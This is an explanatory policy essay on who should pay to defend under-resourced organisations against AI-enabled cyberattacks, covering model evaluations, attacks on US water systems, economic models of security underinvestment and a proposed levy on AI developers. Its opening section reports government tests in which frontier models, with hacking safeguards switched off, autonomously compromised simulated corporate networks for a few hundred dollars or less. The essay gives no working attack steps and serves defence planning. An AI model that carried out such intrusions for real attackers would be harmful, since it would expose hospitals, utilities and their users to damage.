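# Who should pay to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks

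## How AI changes the cost of attack, and who is left exposed

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into other people's computers without permission, usually to steal something, extort money or stop the machines from working. Defence requires spending on staff, newer equipment, monitoring and installing updates on time. Big banks and technology companies pay for all of this. Many water utilities, hospitals, town governments and volunteer software maintainers are under-resourced defenders, meaning that they lack the money or staff to secure themselves even though their failure would harm many people.

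In 2026, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) became able to carry out long stretches of an attack on their own for a few hundred dollars or less. This has intensified an old dispute about who should pay for defensive uplift. Defensive uplift is any gain in defenders' ability to prevent, find, fix or recover from attacks, whether it comes as money, tools, staff or access to AI models.

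### What an attack costs

An attacker typically finds a weakness, uses it to get in and reach the important machines, and then profits by demanding a ransom or selling stolen data. Until recently, most of this needed skilled people. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of such people, not of weak targets, kept the number of attacks down. Well-paid software jobs drew many people with these skills into legal work.

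Finding weaknesses has become easier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, succeeded on 14% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty class. Attackers also move faster once a weakness is public. According to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, the average time between the disclosure of a weakness and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

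The clearest price for the next step, breaking into a network and taking it over, comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find, and its builders followed many standard defensive practices. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median for the older GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. The best single run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

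Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which matter for interpreting the $168 figure. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. No security team monitored the network or responded to the attack. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login credentials. The $168 is therefore the cost of running the models for the middle of an attack on an unguarded network. It leaves out choosing a victim, evading a live response and collecting the money. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this network allowed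 them to show.

Most under-resourced defenders run networks less well built than Zero Energy. Their situation is probably closer to The Last Ones, an easier AI Security Institute (AISI) network that is small and weakly defended, with a planted way in. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to get through it, which is $2,000 of labour at an assumed $100 an hour. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's prices for a test run of standard length as about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. These are prices per attempt, and many attempts fail, but an attacker can afford many failures at $1.19 each.

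Profiting is the step with the least evidence. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help thieves pick out the most valuable stolen files, and they cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents copied data out of a network far faster than people had in similar attacks. But AISI's tests end once the network is compromised, so they don't cover negotiating a ransom or laundering it.

Real attackers have adopted the tools, though later than many officials expected. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had climbed since September. The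 agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This matters for who should pay, because somebody could already have fixed them.

### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone divide organisations by how they treat security. Leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, expect capable attackers and spend accordingly. Trailing-edge organisations, of which there are a great many, run old software, understaff their security roles and install fixes late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training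 in the past year.

For a long time this was a tolerable gamble. Criminals attack when the expected takings exceed the cost of trying, and for most small organisations they did not. Suppose an attack on a clinic has a one-in-ten chance of yielding a $10,000 ransom, so the expected takings are $1,000. If the attack needs a week of a specialist's time, at say $4,000, it isn't worth attempting. At $168 an attempt, even with something added for collecting the ransom, it becomes worthwhile to attack this clinic and thousands like it, though the clinics have done nothing differently.

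Besides cost, fear of prosecution has held attackers back. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken that fear, because investigators identify attackers partly by their working hours, habits and reused tools, and a model acting alone leaves fewer of these traces. AI also lets people with little training attempt attacks that used to take years of study. Criminals may always have spared most targets on purpose to avoid provoking governments, but Murphy and Stone doubt that such restraint can last. It gets harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and attackers are poor judges of the damage they will do. For example, the group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not intended to cause the fuel shortages that followed.

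Their August 2025 paper makes an argument about incentives and includes no count of attacks on small organisations. They assumed that models would keep improving and that criminals would get hold of capable ones. Both assumptions have since held up well.

Well-funded organizations can also be on the trailing edge. Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, a US credit-reporting company with a staffed IT department and an executive in charge of security. In March 2017 it learned of a critical fix for software it used, and installed it everywhere except on one forgotten system. Attackers got in through that system in May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its updates and keep a proper inventory of its machines. It had done neither, and it is not clear that a subsidy would have helped.

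Surnow argues that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses because they have less access to the new defensive tools. Criminals seeking large ransoms prefer rich victims, such as the casino operator Caesars, which paid $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, which paid $19 million in 2026. But rich victims can also buy the best protection. Anthropic limited Mythos to about fifty critical-infrastructure organisations for the first two months after its release, and then to about 200, mostly multinationals. Smaller firms may not be able to afford the computing or the specialists even if they are given access, and the White House has tried to bar foreign firms altogether. Surnow adds that security could become one more barrier keeping small and foreign firms out of markets. A bad attack that costs a large company millions can bankrupt a small one. The forecast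 depends on access staying narrow, and companies and governments can choose to widen it.

### The attacks on American water systems

In the summer of 2026, attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at some of the least protected organisations in the United States. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems under attack in July, many of them connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA's figure refers to individual systems, although some headlines reported it as 100 utilities. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* lists targets in at least 12 states, including 30 community water systems in Minnesota in late July.

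It is less clear how much harm the attacks caused. SecureWorld reports that CISA said none of them caused significant disruption. But utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), and a drop in pressure can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that residents were told to boil their water, and that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for long periods after attackers changed the passwords. Perhaps the agencies mean different things by "significant".

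Suspicion fell on Iran. In April the EPA (2026), the federal environmental regulator, had joined the FBI and other agencies in warning of an Iranian-affiliated campaign against equipment of this kind. The National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* described attribution of the summer attacks as pending while federal investigators worked. There is also no confirmation that the attackers used AI, though they may have. The attacks are good evidence of how exposed small utilities are, but so far they don't show what AI has added.

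The reasoning about profit doesn't apply to every attacker. A small waterworks may well have been protected from thieves because it has little worth stealing. That doesn't deter an attacker who wants disruption. Such attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled labour, and AI makes that cheaper too.

### Who pays for defence now

Each organisation pays first for its own defence. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in cyberdefence spending for 2025, very unevenly spread. Organisations usually also pay when their defences fail. Surnow puts Equifax's legal settlements at $575–700 million, on top of at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements.

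Software suppliers pay for writing fixes, and AI has given them many more to write. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand weaknesses in October 2026, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Suppliers seldom pay for the damage their flaws cause. SolarWinds, for example, escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread to its customers through its software.

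Governments issue warnings, set standards and pursue attackers. CISA's advice to water utilities is free, but a utility still has to find someone to carry it out. Donors fill some of this gap. The largest recent gift is from OpenAI, an AI developer. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* describes a $1 billion commitment to essential services through subsidised access to models, training and technical support. Axios also reports that many of the recipients need more workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting.

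Four terms from economics help to describe what is wrong with this arrangement.

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and is not included in what that person pays. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms, caused more than $4 billion in losses and earned its makers about $250,000. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack. Each organisation that delayed installing it put other people's machines at risk as well as its own, because infected computers spread the program.

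A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Fixes to shared software are the standard example. Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a database program built into many other products, and got it fixed before release. Every SQLite user benefited without paying for the fix.

Free-riding means relying on protection that others pay for without contributing to it. It need not be cynical. A town with one IT worker will reasonably wait for somebody else to check the software it uses, and other towns will do the same.

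Incidence refers to who ultimately bears a charge after prices and wages have adjusted, which may not be the party billed. If a water utility hires a security engineer, its customers will probably pay the salary through their water bills. AI developers could likewise pass on a charge to the hospitals that buy their models.

### Four principles and five answers

Attackers ought to pay, but most can't be made to, so someone else has to bear the cost. People arguing about who that should be tend to appeal to one of four principles, all familiar from disputes over pollution or flood defences.

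One principle is that whoever causes a cost should bear it. Leaving aside the attackers, that could be the AI developer whose model made the attack cheap, the software maker who left the flaw, or the organisation that never installed the fix. How much of the added risk AI developers cause is a disputed factual question.

Another principle is that whoever benefits should pay. A hospital benefits from its own security, and so do its patients and any other hospital that shares its network. The more widely the benefit spreads, the more this principle seems to support funding security through taxes.

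Under the ability-to-pay principle, national treasuries and AI companies would pay rather than small waterworks, regardless of who is at fault.

Finally, the cost can go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that keeps the total bill down. This is often the supplier, who can fix a flaw once where thousands of customers would each have to work around it. Sometimes it is the organisation itself, since taking a pump controller off the open internet may be cheaper than anything a supplier or an AI company could do to protect it.

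The principles conflict, and most proposals lean on more than one. They lead to five main answers:

- AI developers pay through a compulsory levy, a charge on a defined group of firms whose proceeds go only to a stated purpose, here defence. The argument is mainly about cause, with ability to pay in support.
- AI developers contribute voluntarily, mostly in credits, meaning prepaid or discounted use of their models in place of cash. Ability to pay carries most of the weight here.
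- Taxpayers pay, because nearly everyone benefits from working hospitals and clean water, and because governments can raise the money.
- Makers of insecure products pay through legal liability for the harm that follows. Software companies are the usual target and AI companies a possible one, on grounds of cause and cheap prevention.
- Organisations at risk pay for themselves, out of their own budgets and through insurance, since they benefit directly and control their own machines. This is roughly how things work already.

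## Why organisations spend too little on security

Since the early 2000s, economists have found good reasons to expect organisations to spend too little on defences that also protect other people. If an attack hurt only its direct victim, organisations could reasonably be left to pay for their own defence. Each would spend until more protection cost more than it saved, and a subsidy would mostly waste money. Economists also describe defences on which organisations may spend too much, and a new fund should avoid those.

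### What one firm should spend

The standard model of a single firm's decision is due to Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has some information to protect. An attack comes with probability t, and a successful one costs the firm λ dollars. If the firm adds nothing to the security it already has, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. Writing L for t × λ, the firm expects to lose v × L. Spending z dollars lowers the vulnerability to S(z, v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's expected net benefit is

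[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

which is largest at the point where one more dollar of spending cuts expected losses by exactly one dollar.

If a clinic is certain to face an attack that has a 50% chance of succeeding and would cost it $400,000 if it did, its expected loss is $200,000. Suppose that spending z dollars on security cuts the attacker's chance of success to 0.5 ÷ (1 + z/100,000), one of the forms that Gordon and Loeb analyse. The first $10,000 then reduces the expected loss by about $18,000. Each further dollar saves less, and the clinic should stop at about $41,000, because beyond that a dollar of spending saves less than a dollar. The attacker would still have a 35% chance of success, so a breach doesn't prove that the victim spent too little.

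If the clinic had only a 50% chance of facing an attack, its best additional spending would be zero. As AI makes attacks more common, L and the best level of spending both rise, which means many organisations should now be spending more out of self-interest alone.

For two broad families of the function S, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the clinic's case it is about 21%. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that meet all of the original conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% if one technical condition is dropped. He also pointed out that nobody had shown that either of the original families matches a real organisation.

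Two other results from the model matter more for under-resourced defenders. In the second family of functions, very vulnerable assets are so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on them. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing once the vulnerability passes about 70%. The 37% bound also assumes that the firm already employs someone who deals with security and can buy a little more of it at a time. If the upfront cost is large enough, the firm does best to buy none. A town that would have to hire its first security specialist faces such a cost, and its neglect may be rational from its own point of view.

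Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets from their model, so it is poorly suited to a waterworks. They also assumed that nothing a firm does changes how likely it is to be attacked, and they counted only the firm's own losses.

In 2015 Gordon and three co-authors dealt with the last of these omissions. Bono summarises their result in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026): when breaches spread, the best spending for society exceeds the best spending for the firm. Suppose a breach at the clinic would also cost its patients and a partner hospital $400,000. If L includes those losses, the best spending rises from about $41,000 to $100,000, but the clinic has no financial reason to spend the extra $59,000. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US government's Council of Economic Advisers warned of this problem as "rational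 underinvestment" by private firms.

### When several organisations rely on the same defence

The clinic at least controls its own protection, but many defences depend on the efforts of several parties. How those efforts combine strongly affects who pays. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases in which every participant chooses how much effort to make, bears the cost of that effort, and benefits if the shared system keeps working.

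In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Checking shared code for flaws fits this case fairly well, since the hours add up no matter who puts them in. Varian shows that only the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes anything, and everyone else free-rides.

Suppose a bank and a hospital depend on the same free software. If nobody checks it, it will certainly fail this year. One engineer checking it would cut the chance of failure to a half, two to a third and three to a quarter. Each engineer costs $100,000. A failure would cost the bank $900,000 and the hospital $500,000. The bank hires two engineers, because the second saves it $150,000 while a third would save it only $75,000. The hospital hires none, because adding a third would save it only about $42,000. A third engineer would save the bank and hospital about $117,000 in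 total, which is more than the salary, but neither will hire one.

If a donor pays for one engineer, the bank lets one of its own go, so the software is no safer and the donor has in effect given the bank $100,000. Offering slightly more than $25,000 towards a third engineer would make the software safer, because that money pays only for work the bank would not otherwise fund.

The danger of displacement is much smaller when all the users are small. Imagine 1,000 organisations that would each lose $20,000 from a failure. The first engineer would save each of them $10,000, so none will hire one, although together they would save $10 million. A donor who paid for that engineer would displace nobody. Volunteer-maintained software probably falls between these examples, with a few rich users who could pay and many who couldn't. Popularity doesn't help, because in Varian's model with identical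 participants, total effort stays the same as more of them join, while the amount of effort worth making keeps growing.

In the "best shot" case, only the largest single effort counts. Threat research often works like this. If one team works out how a new attack operates and publishes the answer, ten weaker analyses add little. One participant again does all the work, as Google did when it found the SQLite bug for everybody. The work falls to the party that gains the most per dollar, which isn't always the one that can do it most cheaply. A funder should therefore find a capable team and pay it properly, because small grants to many teams would produce a lot of second-best research.

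The weakest-link case is nearly the reverse. Security depends on whoever does least, as in a hospital group where a break-in at one clinic opens the way to the others. The participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, since the rest gain nothing by going beyond it. If the participants are identical, Varian finds that voluntary effort can reach the best level for the group, because anyone who does less is also less secure. They can also get stuck at a lower level, each doing little because the others do little. When their costs differ, the network becomes less reliable as it grows, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive. Money then does the most good at the worst-defended clinic, so the central hospital might sensibly pay for that clinic's security.

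The right penalty also depends on which case applies. In the total-effort case, Varian would fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to the losses a failure causes others. In the weakest-link case, making one party pay for every failure doesn't work, because several parties have to take care at once. A court would need to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fell below it.

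Varian also considers an attacker who works to make the system fail. For each side, he takes the ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to spend all it can and the attacker still keeps trying. Real contests won't switch so abruptly between these outcomes, but the fall in attackers' costs may have moved some town governments from the first to the second.

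### How a neighbour's weakness discourages spending

An organisation with weak security exposes other organisations to danger and reduces the benefit they get from their own security spending. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) developed this idea for airlines, which could screen their own passengers' bags but still had to load unscreened bags from other airlines. They applied the same reasoning to computer networks.

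In a simple example, two firms have linked systems. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 probability of suffering a loss that starts on its own machines and a 0.5 probability of passing a loss on to its partner. A loss costs the victim $1 million, and a firm can suffer only one. Protection costs $150,000 and removes both risks, but it doesn't stop attacks that arrive through the partner. The expected costs are as follows.

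| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A protects** | A: $150,000; B: $150,000 | A: $650,000; B: $200,000 |
| **Firm A does not protect** | A: $200,000; B: $650,000 | A: $600,000; B: $600,000 |

If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose $200,000 from attacks on its own systems. Each has a 0.8 probability of avoiding those attacks, and then a 0.5 probability of losing $1 million through its partner. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $400,000, for a total of $600,000. If only one firm protects itself, it pays $150,000 and still expects to lose $500,000 through its partner. That totals $650,000, so it does better to stay unprotected.

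But if both firms protect themselves, each pays $150,000. Neither would then want to stop, because an unprotected firm with a protected partner expects to lose $200,000. The firms can settle into both protecting themselves or neither doing so, and the second outcome costs them $900,000 more in total.

A small subsidy can move the firms from neither protecting itself to both doing so. If firm A receives slightly more than $50,000 towards protection, protecting itself becomes its better choice even if B does nothing. Once A is protected, B compares $150,000 with $200,000 and protects itself without a subsidy. The payment may not need repeating, since both firms now prefer to stay protected.

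Kunreuther and Heal define the spread probability, 0.5 in this example, as the whole chance that an unprotected partner passes on a loss, not the chance that it does so after a break-in. It can exceed the 0.2 chance of a direct loss only if attackers often use a firm as a route to others without causing it a comparable loss. For a computer virus, which has to infect one machine before it moves to the next, they require the spread probability to be no higher than the direct one. If both were 0.2, our two firms would buy $150,000 of protection unaided. They would get stuck without protection only if it cost between $160,000 and $200,000.

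In a larger network, more firms need subsidies before the rest will buy protection unaided. Suppose both probabilities stay at 0.2, but ten firms are linked so that a break-in at any one can reach all the others. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a firm would pay up to $200,000 for protection if the other nine already had it, but only about $27,000 if none did. At a price of $150,000, subsidies would have to get eight firms to buy protection before the last two would do so unaided. As the network grows, the amount a firm will pay when no others are protected falls towards zero.

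All of this assumes that firms are identical. In later work, Heal and Kunreuther allow firms to differ and explain when one firm's decision can trigger a chain of others. A supplier connected to every other firm is probably a better place to start such a chain than a clinic connected to one partner.

If protection costs more than the $200,000 it would save the firm that buys it, tipping fails. At $300,000 each, the two original firms would still be better off if both were protected than if neither were, but each would rather leave the expense to the other. A subsidy would then have to cover both firms and continue.

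Kunreuther and Heal also discuss remedies other than subsidies. Like a subsidy, a fine on unprotected firms or a rule requiring every firm to protect itself gives firms more reason to invest in security. Firms can sometimes create the same incentive without government by refusing to deal with unprotected partners. A hospital group could refuse to connect clinics that don't meet its security standard, much as airlines could refuse each other's unscreened bags.

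### When defence sends the attacker next door

Unlike the defences discussed so far, some harm the neighbours by shifting risk onto them. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside. Suppose a thief is going to rob one of ten identical houses, chosen at random, so each has a 10% chance of being robbed. If one owner puts up an alarm and a sign, that house becomes safe, but the risk to each of the other nine rises to about 11% because the thief still robs one house.

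Some criminals find targets by scanning the internet for exposed machines. If a utility takes its pump controllers offline, it no longer appears in the scan, and the attackers move on to utilities that still appear. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, which builds on Varian's cases, includes a "weakest target" game of this kind, in which only the least protected participant suffers.

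*Alarming Behavior* finds that burglar alarms measurably divert burglars to homes without them, but concludes that the alarms' overall effect on society is probably still positive.

Hidden protection, by contrast, helps neighbours. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car so that the police can find it after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have the device, so it makes stealing any car riskier but doesn't make the car it's in less likely to be stolen than others. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50% in Boston after the device went on sale, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though other things may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas one more transmitter produced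 fifteen times as much benefit to society as it cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit, so people bought far too few, and insurers' discounts were much too small to make up the difference.

Cybersecurity has plausible counterparts. A defender can plant decoy files that raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. A hospital can keep tested backups where intruders can't reach them. If criminals can't tell in advance which hospitals have done this, the ransom they can expect from any hospital falls. Nobody seems to have measured this effect as carefully as Ayres and Levitt did for cars, and their factor of fifteen shouldn't be applied to cybersecurity.

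AI may also weaken the case against visible defences, which is that they redirect attackers to other targets. Redirection happens because attackers have limited time. A criminal group with five skilled people can pursue only so many companies. When an attempt costs a few dollars of computing, the group can try every target that looks profitable. One company's better defences then add little to the risk for others, which the group would have attacked anyway. Redirection would persist where attacks still depend on scarce human labour, perhaps to negotiate ransoms, or where a government wants to disrupt a waterworks and has little preference about which one.

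### What Bono proves about AI, and what he conjectures

Bono's May 2026 paper combines many of these ideas in a model of AI-assisted attack and defence. In the model, the attacker's AI makes attacks more powerful and also makes existing defences less effective, because attackers direct their efforts at getting past them. Bono calls this second effect the adversarial discount. It grows with the defender's own spending, since a larger defence gives the attacker more to gain from finding a way round it.

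His main result is about how well a defender combines its warning signals. An organisation has N attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker might get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Its capacity to process warnings is s, which it has to divide among them. The value of γ runs from 0, if a warning on one surface is no help on the others, to 1, if it helps on every surface equally. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio of what one more unit does for the attacker to what it does for the defender is

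R = αN ÷ (δ₀ × s × [1 + γ(N − 1)])

where α measures the power of the attacker's AI and δ₀ the effectiveness of the defender's. With ten surfaces and no sharing of signals, R is ten times as high as it would be with one surface. With γ at one half it is only 1.8 times as high. With full sharing the number of surfaces drops out completely.

This proof is about a simplified organisation, and the formula above relies heavily on the assumption that the capacity to deal with warnings stays fixed as the number of surfaces grows, as it would with a single team of analysts. Bono shows that the disadvantage shrinks if capacity grows too, and AI tools that read alerts cheaply might make it grow. He also takes γ as given and doesn't model what it would cost to raise it.

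Bono's proofs about this equation cover only a single defender. He then considers many defenders facing an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected payoff. He suggests that each defender spends too much on its own protection, because part of what it buys is diverting the attacker to another target, and too little on pooling warning signals, because it bears the full cost of contributing but receives only a share of the benefit. He acknowledges that he has not derived this as an equilibrium of a model with many defenders.

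The claim about pooled signals seems the safer of the two because it rests on the same reasoning as the argument about free-riding on shared code. An organisation can connect warnings across its own systems, but it can't see a campaign that has reached fifty other companies unless they tell it. Bono accepts that pooling won't stop a break-in at a supplier from spreading to customers through its software, though shared signals may help them notice what the intruders do next.

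The claim about overspending is weaker because it assumes that the number of attacks is fixed and defence only changes who gets attacked. In Varian's model, an attacker who faces good enough defences gives up, and if enough organisations improve together, some criminals presumably leave cybercrime. Organisations that don't install updates on time also seem unlikely to be overspending. If Bono's claim holds, it probably applies to banks competing to be less attractive targets than other banks, and much less to waterworks.

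### Which defences deserve a subsidy

The best defences to fund are those whose benefits nobody can keep for themselves, such as fixes to widely used free software, published research on new attacks, and systems for pooling warnings. The funder should pay for work that nobody is already doing, since otherwise it covers a bill that a rich user would have paid. It also makes sense to pay whoever can do the work most cheaply, which will often be a specialist team and seldom the organisations at risk.

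Connected networks should get support too, directed at their weakest members and at those through which an attack would spread furthest. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about financial firms that rely on AI agents. In their model, firms underspend on prevention in proportion to how far a failure can spread through the system. They stress that their numbers are only illustrative. They are also less hopeful than Bono about detection, because they study harm that can't be reversed once it begins and assume that a reviewer can't step in before then. A city's water supply may have some failures like that, and for those it would be unwise to spend the whole subsidy on better alarms.

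The case for a subsidy is weakest for visible protection at a self-contained organisation that can afford it. A retailer that buys better monitoring keeps most of the benefit, and may divert some attacks to other retailers. Whether diversion helps society depends on who is attacked instead. If stronger defences at a children's hospital send a ransom gang to a casino, society gains even though the number of attacks is the same. Subsidising visible defences is therefore reasonable where a failure would do unusual harm to outsiders. The subsidy works better if it covers all such organisations in a region at once, so that none of them becomes an easier target than the rest.

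The reasons organisations underspend don't settle who should pay. As Kunreuther and Heal point out, a fine gives a firm the same reason to protect itself as a subsidy of equal size, and if the fine works, nobody has to pay it. For a company like Equifax, which had the money but neglected its security, a penalty looks much better than a grant. But the models assume that an organisation can find the money for any protection worth buying. A town with one IT worker may not be able to, and a fine would then leave it with even less to spend on security.

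## The case for a compulsory levy on AI developers

AI developers sell a capability that has made cyberattacks cheaper, and they could afford defences that a small town or a waterworks cannot. A levy would require them to contribute.

### Why developers, and why compulsion

A developer earns money when people use its model but doesn't pay for the extra security a hospital has to buy when AI makes attacks cheaper, so that cost is an externality. The strength of this argument for a levy depends on how much of the added danger comes from developers, which is disputed.

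Developers also create work for others even when nobody misuses a model. When a company uses its model to find flaws in free software, the maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write and test a fix, and get it installed. OSS Funded's *Issue #10* (2026), a newsletter about how free software gets its money, relays a report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects, or nearly six per project. Fixing them makes everyone safer, but the work falls to the maintainers. As an example of the funding available to maintainers, the same newsletter reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language used across much of the web, raised $730,534 from 536 donors in 2025 and used it to fund 11 developers.

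Developers are also easy to bill, because only a few companies sell frontier models and they already meter their customers' use to charge for it. By contrast, millions of organisations rely on free software, and collecting a few dollars from each would cost more than it raised.

One reason to make the payments compulsory is that developers who now give voluntarily can stop. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, the company wants defenders to use up its $1 billion in subsidised access within six months. Nothing obliges OpenAI to give another billion, and a town that has reorganised its security around the subsidy will still have to defend itself after it ends.

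Developers can also free-ride on each other. Suppose three of them would each gain $400 million from $600 million of repairs to shared software, perhaps because fewer attacks would mean less pressure to restrict their models. None would pay the $600 million alone, and each would prefer that the other two pay. A law that charged each of them $200 million would leave all three better off. A developer could therefore sincerely support a levy while giving very little voluntarily.

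### The Great Refactor Fund

Jen Easterly, who ran CISA until January 2025 and now heads the security-conference company RSAC, wants the United States and its allies to set up a $1 billion Great Refactor Fund for open-source software, with AI companies as the main contributors. The software-security vendor ReversingLabs quotes her reasoning: "If their models can industrialize vulnerability discovery, they should help industrialize vulnerability remediation". A levy could pay for the fund.

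The name comes from *The Great Refactor*, a smaller plan that Bradley and Sastry proposed in 2025. (To refactor code is to restructure it without changing what it does.) They wanted to use AI to translate widely used free software into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. These errors let an attacker read or overwrite memory that a program should never touch, and they account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in the older code. The plan aimed to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030. It requested $100 million from the US government, so taxpayers would have paid.

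Easterly wants her fund to do more by the end of 2028. It would map and test one billion lines of critical code, harden the 250 million lines that pose the greatest risk, and then rewrite, mathematically check or continuously protect at least 100 million lines. She would start with an atlas showing which programs depend on which others, build an AI system to find and fix flaws, and pay maintainers and reviewers directly. Her budget is ten times Bradley and Sastry's, but her 100-million-line target is the same size as theirs, so most of the extra money would presumably go to mapping, testing and wages.

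Easterly wants to prevent the next Heartbleed or Log4j, two flaws that exposed much of the internet in 2014 and 2021. Heartbleed was a memory error. Log4j is written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors, so translating it into Rust would not have removed the flaw. More testing and a few paid maintainers might have helped.

Security specialists who spoke to ReversingLabs mostly liked the idea but doubted the timetable. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs pointed out that programming communities use incompatible tools to build their software, and that a map of dependencies starts going out of date almost immediately. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck worried about a cycle, which he called a "self-licking ice cream cone", in which AI produces many findings, many of them doubtful, and more AI then writes fixes that may contain new flaws for AI to find. His concern is a good reason to spend much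 of the money on human reviewers and to judge the fund by how many fixes get installed.

Nothing in ReversingLabs's account suggests that contributions to Easterly's fund would be compulsory. It describes no tax, no formula for dividing the bill among companies and no penalty for refusing. Easterly argues that the companies ought to contribute, and a levy is one way to pay for the fund if they don't.

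The fund would also leave much of the problem unaddressed. The water utilities attacked in July 2026 had connected pump controllers to the open internet, and better library code would not have fixed that. To help those utilities, a legislature would have to give the levy a wider purpose than Easterly gives her fund.

Alan Shimel, a technology publisher, thinks funders should coordinate before raising more money. *Let's Coordinate Before We Raise Another Billion Dollars*, his article in Security Boulevard, describes a field coping with "an explosion of fragmented solutions". The number of funders supports his view. IBM and Red Hat had just announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment to help companies secure the open-source software they use. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits, OpenAI had a separate scheme for maintainers, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency was paying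 for audits and security work. Two funders can easily pay to check the same program while nobody checks another. Another danger, in Varian's model, is that new money lets a rich user stop paying for work it would have funded anyway.

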